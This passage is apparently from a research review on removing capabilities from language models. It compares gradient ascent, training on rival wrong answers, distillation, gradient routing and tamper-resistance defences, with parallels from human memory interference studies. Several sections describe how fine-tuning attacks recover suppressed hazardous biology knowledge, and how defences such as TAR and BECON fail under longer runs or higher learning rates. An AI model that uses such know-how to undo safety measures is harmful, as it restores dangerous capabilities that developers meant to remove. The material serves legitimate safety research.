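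Lists that share categories are closer to the A-B, A-C design than lists that don't, so this is evidence that rival material can damage what people have stored. That conclusion depends on what counts as storage loss. Bäuml used the term for the break-up of a pair, and people could often still recall one of its words. He also acknowledged a different explanation, from SAM, in which the category name becomes a poorer cue as more words share it. He did not fit such a model to his data, and said the question would remain open if one fitted equally well.

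Research on consolidation, the process by which new memories become stable, gives a different reason to think that later learning can cause lasting loss. In 1900 Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker gave people six pairs of syllables, then a second list either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. When they tested people an hour and a half later, the second list had reduced memory for the first only if it came after 17 seconds. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that this kind of interference causes most everyday forgetting. Forming any new memory, or even hard mental work, uses resources that the brain needs to stabilise recent memories.

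Experiments with sleep and with animals support the idea. Bruce Ekstrand found that people recalled 81% of word pairs a day later if they slept straight after learning them, but only 66% if they slept just before the test. Iván Izquierdo and colleagues trained rats to avoid stepping off a platform. Putting the rats in an unfamiliar enclosure one hour after training impaired their memory of the platform, but doing so six hours after training did not. A drug that blocks a cellular process involved in forming memories prevented the impairment.

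This does not show that a rival response erases an old one, because the rats' enclosure had nothing to do with the platform and a night's sleep protects memories from all kinds of later activity. Wixted thinks interference between responses to the same cue is almost certainly a problem of retrieval. The vulnerable memories are also recent, whereas a developer would be trying to remove knowledge a model acquired much earlier, in pretraining. MacLeod cites a competing 2019 theory by Andrew Yonelinas and colleagues, who attribute most forgetting to interference from changing contexts and argue against consolidation.

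### Wrong answers as obfuscation

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument about language models that closely resembles McGeoch's. It classes training a model on wrong answers as obfuscation, because this adds new connections and leaves the original one in place. A question that rules out the wrong answers may then bring back the right one.

They count a fact as removed when the model is as uncertain about the answer as a model that never saw the fact in training. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. With natural logarithms, entropy is zero when the model is sure of one answer and 1.61 when it gives five answers equal probability. Training on a few wrong answers moves probability from the true answer to them, so entropy should stay too low to meet this definition.

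Sun and colleagues tested this by trying to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time. Their main example of obfuscation was WHP+, an existing method that generates passages about other people, replaces the names with the target's name, and trains the model on the result. They also tested NPO, which they classify as obfuscation even though it supplies no replacement answer. They dropped NPO after the first test because it damaged the model's knowledge of other people.

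Their alternative, DF-MCQ, trains the model to be undecided. For each target, they had a language model write 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. They did not need to know the correct answers, because the training pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality:

Loss = KL(model, equal probabilities) + KL(model, original model)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term applies to questions about the target. The second applies to questions about other people and keeps those answers close to the original model's.

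When asked open questions about the targets, the WHP+ model usually invented an answer, such as that the Italian writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York City. It declined to answer only 9% of the time, against 93% for the DF-MCQ model. The false information also spread beyond the targets themselves. One target was born in the German village of Rantzau, and the WHP+ model now placed the village in New York State.

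Multiple-choice questions showed that WHP+ had left some knowledge accessible. With five options, the original model answered 74% correctly, the WHP+ model 37%, and the DF-MCQ model 19%, about the same as guessing. Average entropy was 1.10 for WHP+ and 1.61, the maximum, for DF-MCQ. The wrong answers taught by WHP+ had therefore eliminated roughly 70% of the original model's advantage over guessing. DF-MCQ did more harm to related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on that knowledge fell from 77% to 63% with DF-MCQ and to 73% with WHP+.

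Yes-or-no questions are less informative about WHP+, because its model said yes to every wrong answer as well as every correct one. Sun and colleagues found that the more effectively WHP+ hid the facts when the model was asked open questions, the more often the model said yes to everything about the target. It had learned to say yes to questions that named the target, so its answers no longer showed whether its knowledge had survived.

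The same problem affects the evidence for DF-MCQ. The training rewarded equal probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so maximum entropy on new questions in that format shows that the training worked but doesn't show how. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate until the model responded that it had no information about the target, so refusal isn't independent evidence either. A model could pass both tests by recognising the target's name and then giving the options equal probabilities or refusing to answer, while the facts stayed in its weights.

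The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test of DF-MCQ, since its training did not use that format. When the prompt required a yes or a no, the DF-MCQ model answered yes for 78% of the correct answers and for 58% to 75% of the wrong ones, depending on how Sun and colleagues chose the wrong answers. The model barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, which is good evidence that the facts had become hard to retrieve in more than one format. Only 23 questions contained a correct answer, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance or to clues such as a name that suggests a nationality.

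Sun and colleagues argue that deleting a connection is the easiest way for training to make the options equally likely. This remains a conjecture, because they did not look for the connection in the weights or run a relearning test. They see no sharp boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, and expect that training on enough different wrong answers would eventually remove the fact. If so, the weakness they found in WHP+ may come from using too few wrong answers, rather than from using wrong answers at all.

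## The case that lasting removal needs new weights or missing data

The most sceptical view is that suppression and rival answers share a flaw. Both train a model to give particular outputs, but many different sets of weights can give the same outputs. Pretraining builds weights that help with many kinds of text at once, not a separate set for each capability. Fine-tuning can change an answer through a small adjustment that blocks the original answer but leaves the structure that produced it in place, so relearning only has to undo the adjustment. On this view, a capability is permanently absent only if the weights that supported it no longer exist or never formed.

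### Imitating a model that never learned

Sun and colleagues suspected that training on wrong answers fails when there are too few of them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested something close to an ideal set of replacement answers. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model with the same design, on only the English tokens. Because the oracle never learned Korean, its predictions for Korean text are the best available target for a model that should forget the language.

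The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. They trained another model in the same way on the same text, but started it from random weights. All three models now behaved almost identically.

Then they fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights, and took the fastest recovery as the worst case. The model that had previously learned Korean regained it quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared in a larger model meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

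The two students had the same targets and gave the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from the weights they started with. Testing their answers could not have revealed it. This is strong evidence that changing a model's outputs, even to good replacement answers, does not by itself remove a capability. It is weaker evidence about interference. The oracle's response to Korean is an ignorant guess spread over many tokens, whereas Barnes and Underwood's participants practised a definite new word for every cue. A confident competing answer might damage the old association more than an uncertain one, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

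### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. A developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues instead used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on forget-set text. When they distilled these models into students that started from random weights, the students relearned the removed capabilities much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

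The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher had 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Starting from random weights means paying for a new training run. The researchers therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the old weights without discarding them completely:

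1. Unlearn: suppress the capability with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. Noise: copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher on unlabelled pretraining text. Stop when it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the text.

The formula for the damage is

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N

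Here N is a set of random weights like those of a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. If α is 0, the copy is unchanged, and if α and β are both 1, it is a new random network. In their main comparison with other methods, the researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, so each weight shrank to 40% of its value and gained noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. Most of the protection came from shrinking the weights, and changing β usually made little difference.

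In the Korean task, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computing used for repair, and even an α of 0.2 helped. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

UNDO therefore mainly saves labelling. Its compute would come on top of the training run that produced the original model. The results were also weaker on real hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed the relearning of biology and cybersecurity in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but scores on a broad academic test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods made similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus, compared with 20%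 to 35% in the small tasks.

Damaging a model doesn't guarantee that a dangerous capability has been removed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random change can move the weights far from their original values and simply ruin the model. It found that this distance predicts resistance to relearning less reliably than a measure of how selectively a method changes the weights.

Distillation can also pass on more than a teacher's visible behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. The teacher and student came from the same base model, just as UNDO's student comes from its teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences can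 also pass between models with different starting weights, though usually much more weakly.

In both studies the teacher displayed the trait, whereas UNDO's teacher has learned to suppress it. The slow relearning in the Korean and arithmetic tasks suggests that UNDO's teacher passed on little in those cases. A developer would still have to test each distilled model, because a teacher may pass something on even when the student starts fresh.

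### Confining a capability to removable weights

A developer can train a model so that a capability forms in a part of the network that is easy to delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which weights each piece of text could change. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On the text they wanted it to forget, they reduced or reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on the retain set.

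Anyone who can label dangerous text for routing could instead filter it out of the training data. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on the subject tends to train that part too. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's activations, and that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words. With incomplete labels, routing removed a topic from a small model trained on children's stories better than filtering did.

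Routing can also harm the rest of the model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to isolate memorised passages. The model's general performance was worse than a normal model's even before any neurons were deleted, and deleting them still did harm.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this drawback with a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

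The researchers then fine-tuned several models on biology and counted the steps each took to match a model trained on everything. A model treated with RMU needed 50 steps, and a model trained without biology articles needed 325. The SGTM model needed 350, as did a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as leaving the material out of training.

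In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the Spanish text. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leak shrank as models grew, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several capabilities at once, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch modules on for trusted users and delete them before publishing the weights. One training run therefore covers every combination of subjects,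 while filtering needs a separate run for each combination.

The measure of how much a model still knew about a subject was the share of a normal model's training needed to reach the same error on text about that subject. When half the training data had no labels, this share was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even 0.60 does not mean that the model kept most of its expertise, because predicting the text of a virology paper depends largely on ordinary command of English. With complete labels, GRAM resisted a limited amount of fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt.

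All these methods require the developer to decide what to remove before pretraining, so they can't help with a model that already exists. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They expect that no method could cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

### Making suppression harder to undo

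Other researchers have tried to make ordinary unlearning survive relearning. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that standard methods add a single inhibitor that blocks everything in the forget set. Relearning any part of the material would then switch off the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

Their remedy is to build several inhibitors. They divide the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while retaining B and C, then unlearns A and B while retaining C, and finally unlearns all three. Later reteaching B should switch off the inhibitors that cover B but leave the one that covers only A.

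In a simple classification task with two parts, A and B, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. The barrier worked in only one direction, since relearning A brought accuracy on B back to 96%. Qian and colleagues found a similar one-way barrier when they combined the method with RMU in Zephyr-7B. The barrier was weaker when they fine-tuned the model on raw text instead of multiple-choice questions.

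Someone who has material from the first part therefore faces little resistance. If the hypothesis is right, the method also supports the sceptics' case, because it adds barriers to reaching the knowledge without removing it.

Two newer methods interfere more directly with relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) extends unlearning to minor components of a model's activations, which reduced how much hazardous knowledge fine-tuning recovered. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) pushes the inputs to gates inside the network so far below zero that the gates hardly respond to small changes, so gradient descent gets almost no signal there.

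### How long the protection lasts

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat such defences as ways to slow training and ask how much delay they can provide. They fine-tuned models on hazardous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives results for the lowest and highest rates. TAR is a method designed to resist tampering, and the filtered model comes from the Deep Ignorance study.

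| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Result at the lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 44% after 510 steps | 50 |
| Trained on strongly filtered data | 41% | Not tested | 126 |
| Untreated Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | Passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

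TAR looks almost impossible to reverse at the lowest rate, but it fails within 66 steps at the highest. No earlier unlearning method that Rosati and colleagues tested prevented recovery at every rate. The filtered model resisted recovery longest even though it started with a higher score than the unlearned ones, so a low score after treatment is a poor guide to how long the protection will last. This comparison is rough because the filtered model had a different training history from the Llama models.

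The researchers' own defence, SpecDef, did withstand ordinary fine-tuning. Training becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the slope of the loss changes. SpecDef greatly increases this curvature by enlarging certain values in a few weight matrices, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. When SpecDef's settings were high enough, fine-tuning wrecked the model at every learning rate they tried.

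They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model, though the resources this takes grow in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. It does not apply to attackers who can afford to train or distil their own model.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). They argue that high curvature is not enough, because training can still make fast progress if the loss on dangerous material is steep. A small step of length ρ lowers that loss by roughly ρ times the size of its gradient. Their method, BECON, therefore shrinks this gradient as well as distorting the curvature.

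Zephyr-7B relearned less hazardous biology with BECON and NPO combined than with NPO alone. After three passes through the retraining material, accuracy had risen from 26% to 51% with NPO alone, but was still 26% with BECON added. When fine-tuned on 60 examples, the model reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

This is consistent with the earlier findings. Rosati and colleagues looked for any learning rate that would bring the knowledge back, but they did not test the BECON defence. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of passes and examples in their biology test, but did not report results at different learning rates.

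The researchers did vary the learning rate in a separate experiment on harmful requests, where the protection wore off. The model gave harmful responses to 1% of requests after five passes through the training data, 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty. At the highest learning rates the figure was about 55%, similar to that for two older defences. They conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

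Both papers can therefore be right. A defence can stop a short attempt and still fail against a longer or more aggressive one. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can limit the length and learning rate of each run, so a defence that only delays relearning may be enough. If the weights are public, the attacker can choose both the length and the learning rate.

### The reply from defenders of rival answers

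Defenders of fine-tuning on rival answers can accept most of this evidence and still object to what the alternatives require. UNDO at its strongest needs most of a second training run, and GRAM needs the developer to anticipate the danger. Fine-tuning on rival answers takes far less compute, and a developer can repeat it whenever a new hazard is discovered.

Filtering also misses some hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that missed 2% of hazardous biology text, even though using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. Only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. The filtered model's starting score of 41%, well above guessing, suggests that knowledge can survive even strong filtering.

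The more fundamental reply is that removal can't be required to prevent relearning, because no treatment can make a model unable to learn. Even the filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps, and Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models were easy to retrain. If relearning takes an attacker at least as much effort as teaching a model that never had the knowledge, whatever remains in the weights gives them no advantage, or no "savings" in psychologists' terms.

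This standard is easier to meet than an exact match with a retrained model, which may be impossible. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the outcome of unlearning can depend on the order of a model's earlier training stages. A method that uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores that order therefore cannot always reproduce the retrained model. But a treated model could differ from a retrained one in many ways and still need just as much training to relearn the removed capability.

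Ordinary unlearning falls well short of even the easier standard. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated with RMU relearned biology in a seventh of the steps that the strictly filtered model needed. But neither the RMU model, whose activations were scrambled, nor the other unlearned models in the table had learned a specific false answer to each question. Their quick recovery counts against suppression, but it doesn't show how much retraining an attacker would save if a model had been trained on such answers.

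## What each kind of training does to the old answer in a network

Part of the difference between gradient ascent and training on a rival answer follows from the arithmetic a language model uses to turn scores into probabilities. The model gives every possible answer a score. An answer's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers, so only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. An answer that scores 2.3 points higher than another is about ten times as likely.

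### One question with four answers

Suppose a question has four possible answers, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The first is the old answer, which the developer wants to remove, and the second is the rival. One step of ordinary training on an answer raises its score by h × (1 − p) and lowers every other score by h × p, where h is the step size and p is each answer's own current probability. Gradient ascent on an answer instead lowers its score and raises the others, by the same amounts.

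| Answer | Probability | Change in score after one ascent step | Change in score after one rival step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 | −0.10h | −0.90h |
| Second (the rival) | 0.05 | +0.05h | +0.95h |
| Third | 0.03 | +0.03h | −0.03h |
| Fourth | 0.02 | +0.02h | −0.02h |

The training step on the rival answer lowers the old answer's score nine times as far as the step of gradient ascent on the old answer. When a model is nearly sure of an answer, the loss on that answer is almost flat, so ascent changes the score only slightly. The loss on the rival is steep because the model gives it a probability of only 5%.

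Ascent later becomes the faster of the two. Once the old answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, ascent lowers its score by 0.99h a step, while the rival update lowers it by only 0.01h. Ascent therefore keeps lowering the score after its slow start, while rival training levels off after a fast one. The next table shows both for 100 steps, with h set to 1. The lead is the second answer's score minus the old answer's, and it starts at −2.9.

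| Steps | Old answer's probability, ascent | Old answer's probability, rival | Second answer's lead, ascent | Second answer's lead, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 | about one in a billion | 0.02 | 20 | 3.8 |
| 100 | effectively zero | 0.004 | 180 | 5.6 |

In this toy case, prolonged ascent leaves the larger gap to close. Retraining the old answer closes almost two points of the gap per step at first. The old answer catches up in about three steps after 100 rival steps, but needs about 90 after 100 ascent steps. This is the opposite of what the interference view predicts.

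The result depends on when training stops. The lead is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so two treatments that stop at the same probabilities leave the same lead. Ascent lowers the old answer's probability to 1% in about 12 steps and rival training does so in about 40, but neither has an advantage if both stop at 1%.

The toy case also has only the four scores, so it cannot store a memory anywhere else. A real network computes its scores from weights in many layers, and it uses the same weights to answer other questions. Any lasting advantage of rival answers must therefore come from those deeper layers, or from how relearning one fact brings back others.

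### Where the lost probability goes

After ten steps of ascent in the toy case, the second answer's probability has risen from 5% to 62%, although nobody trained the model on it. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that when training pushes one answer down, the most likely remaining answer gains probability, while answers that were already unlikely tend to lose it. The effect is worst when the answer being pushed down is already unlikely, and ascent keeps pushing hard on such answers.

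Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred reply to each prompt over a rejected one. They used models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, almost every kind of reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The exception was a sequence built from the model's own most likely token at each position. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger rise than ordinary fine-tuning had produced for the preferred replies (from −130 to −90). Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes start repeating themselves after DPO.

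They weakened the effect by first training the model on the rejected replies too, so that these were no longer unlikely when DPO began. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's replies 65% of the time after two passes of DPO and 69% after four. This supports their explanation, although Claude's preference was weaker, at 52% and 60%.

Squeezing is a problem for capability removal because the most likely remaining answer may be a paraphrase of the old one. Training the model on a rival answer lets the developer choose where the probability goes.

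Training the model towards a rival answer during gradient ascent does not necessarily prevent squeezing. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calculated that the effect cancels out when training lowers one single-word answer and raises a different one after the same prompt. With longer answers, the raising and lowering happen in the same context only until the wording diverges, and after that squeezing can build up. In a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 words, raising chosen words alone made the predictions flatter, while raising some and lowering an equal number of others concentrated the predictions on a few words. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to oversized gradients from answers the model already finds easy to reject. If so, NPO should do less harm, because its push against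 an answer weakens as the answer becomes rarer.

Training a model on rival answers also has side effects. Ren and Sutherland found that ordinary fine-tuning on a set of questions and replies made the model more likely to answer one question with the reply to another. A developer who trained a model on thousands of false answers could therefore expect it to give some of them in reply to other questions.

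### When the forget set resembles the retain set

The steady push of gradient ascent also caused the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed. In their experiment, forgetting improved only briefly before it too got worse. A retain term is meant to prevent such damage, but it works less well when the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained have much in common.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested ascent on image classifiers, with and without steps on the retain set. It compared the predictions of 100 treated models with those of 100 models retrained without the forget set. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images, but only at particular learning rates and stopping points, which nobody could have picked without the retrained models for comparison.

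One problem with ascent is that it can drive the error on the forget set far above that of a retrained model. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on new data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability of these two accuracies differing by at least ε is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²), where m is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 images and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%.

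They also give a small example. A classifier has to separate eight positive points from six negative ones, and its best boundary gets 13 right. The developer wants it to forget two of four positive points that sit in the same place. Retraining without them would leave the boundary where it was, with 11 of the remaining 12 points correct. Under ascent, the two forgotten points cancel out the two that should stay. The boundary then moves to correctly classify the one negative point it used to miss, and it misclassifies the two positive points that should stay. Further training on the retain set may not repair this, because the new boundary can be a local minimum, where any small change increases the loss. In another simple model, they found cases where ascent ended further from the retrained solution than the untreated model had been.

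Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, worked out how such damage spreads. For linear regression with a single forgotten example, their formula for how far gradient difference moves the prediction on any input a from the retrained model's prediction reduces to

Gap on a = (ρ/n) × K_af × e / [1 − (ρ/n) × K_ff]

n is the number of training examples, ρ is the strength of the ascent term, and e is the error a retrained model would make on the forgotten example. K_af measures how much the forgotten example overlaps with input a, after allowing for what the retained data already determine. K_ff measures the forgotten example's overlap with itself, and is larger for more unusual examples. If K_af is zero, input a is unaffected. The denominator makes strong ascent risky. The gap doubles when (ρ/n) × K_ff is 0.5 and grows tenfold when it is 0.9, and at 1 there is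 no stable solution.

The formula is exact only for linear models, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to networks by approximation. They also trained handwritten-digit classifiers with several methods until each one's error on the forget set matched a retrained model's. The classifiers still behaved very differently from one another.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) reported a more favourable result for ascent in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They proved that one ascent step of the right size can bring a simple network close to the retrained one. This doesn't contradict the failures above, because the proof assumes that different training examples have almost nothing in common, and a single step cannot diverge as repeated steps can. The result offers little reassurance about dangerous biology, which has a great deal in common with ordinary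 biology.

All three papers use the retrained model as their standard. But a developer removing a dangerous capability would not mind if the model did worse than a retrained one on hazardous questions. The drawback of ascent here is the damage it does to overlapping knowledge.

### Memorizing first, then reversing

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent by training in the opposite direction. They first make the model memorize the forget set even better, while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original. Then they extrapolate from the memorizing model through the original and out the other side:

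θ_forget = θ_original + α × (θ_original − θ_memorized)

Each θ is a full set of weights, and α sets how far the weights move. The training uses ordinary gradient descent, so it can't diverge as gradient ascent does.

They tested this on Llama2-7B with a benchmark of invented authors. Forget quality measures how closely a treated model resembles a retrained one, which scores 1. Gradient ascent scored 0.014. The best version of extrapolation scored 0.068, still far below 1, and its general performance was slightly above the original model's. Extrapolating further by raising α from 4 to 8 lowered the basic version's score from 0.063 to 0.032.

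The method is closer to ascent than its description suggests. If the memorizing stage were one small step, reversing it would be exactly one ascent step. Over many steps the two differ, because the memorizing gradient shrinks as the model learns the text, which limits the total change to the weights. In its basic form the method supplies no new answer, so it is a form of suppression, though a more controlled one than ascent.

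### Many ways to make "Paris" unlikely

Training can lower the probability of an answer without changing the stored fact behind it. To make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", training could weaken the link between France and Paris, but it could also damage the model's understanding of the word "capital" or its expectation of a name after "is". In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the weight changes involved and estimated that unlearning this fact also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

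*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a forum post on related work, puts the figure for Rome and Italy at about 75%. The effect hardly reached languages with other alphabets and did not extend to false statements such as "The capital of Italy is Paris". The post concludes that the model was mostly forgetting how to understand the English word "capital".

This may explain why relearning works so well. If unlearning a hazardous fact mainly breaks general biology concepts, an attacker can repair them by training the model on other biology text, and the hazardous fact returns with them. Sondej and Yang tested the idea with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. They split each run at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting from before that point mostly survived the attack, but later forgetting mostly did not. They chose the 0.1% threshold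 by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, examined where unlearning and fine-tuning attacks change a model. They split the model's activations on hazardous biology text into directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along each. The top directions corresponded to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while specific hazardous content appeared in the lower ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on the retain set. A fine-tuning attack and the standard unlearning methods changed the same part of the network. Within the directions they analysed, the attack made 34% of its changes in the top 50, and the unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of theirs there.

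RepSelect weakens the top directions before each unlearning update, cutting their share to about 6%. After a fine-tuning attack, the remaining reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method, for the same loss of general performance. RepSelect uses no rival answers, so suppression alone can last much longer when it changes the right part of the network. This weakens the case that a rival is necessary.

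The training target also affects which abilities the model loses. When Sondej and Yang directly lowered the score of the unwanted answer, the model stopped recalling it but could still pick it out in multiple-choice questions. When they disrupted the model's internal activations instead, it lost both abilities. This resembles the difference between free recall and McGovern's matching test in people.

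The mathematics of training gives no reason to think that training on a rival answer is more selective than training against the old one. A step changes a layer's weights by the product of the activations entering it and the error signal coming back from the output. Both kinds of training use the same question, so on the first step the incoming activations are the same and only the error signal differs. A step towards "Lyon" should therefore disturb the idea of a capital city about as much as a step away from "Paris" does.

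Training on a rival answer might still limit the total damage, because the updates shrink once the model has learned that answer. Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning runs suppressed the capability more before an attack but held up less well afterwards. If late updates do most of the unnecessary damage, training that levels off has an advantage. The researchers did not test training on false answers in either of their papers, so this is a guess.

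The forum post also lists many failed attempts to make the removal hold up well against fine-tuning. Some tried to make training erase a capability instead of drowning it out, for example by only allowing weights or activations to shrink.

### Changing the model instead of the method

Researchers had long suspected that knowledge is hard to remove cleanly when a network represents it together with knowledge it should keep, a condition they call entanglement. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, links damage to retained images with how similarly the network represents them and the forgotten images. But most studies varied the data or the removal method, and those changes could have affected the results in other ways.

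In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied how entangled biology was with other subjects in each model. They did this by using SGTM, the method that confines learning from biology articles to reserved weights, for a share of the training that ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models. They left the reserved weights in place afterwards because they did not need to finish the removal. By three measures, the models' internal representations of biology and other subjects moved further apart as the share of SGTM training grew.

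They then applied three removal methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting. With a form of gradient ascent, the damage in the least entangled models was about a quarter of that in the most entangled one. The ratio was similar with RMU, though RMU did little damage to any of the models. The third method, which moves the weights as far as possible from their original values while training on the retain set, did about 1.3 times as much damage in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones, and the margins of error overlapped.

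This is good evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, although SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, showed the same pattern with two of the methods and a less clear one with RMU. Wybitul and colleagues did not train rival answers, but if a shared representation causes the damage, a rival answer would have to work through the same shared weights.

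### Barnes and Underwood's experiment in a network

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen repeated the A-B, A-C experiment with a small neural network. They trained it to give B when it received A, then to give C, with an extra input that marked which list was being tested. After the same amount of practice on the second list, Barnes and Underwood's participants had recalled about half of the first list, but the network recalled almost none of it. When asked for B, the network tended to produce something close to C. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. Changing the size of the network, the learning rate or the amount of practice on the first list did not solve the problem.

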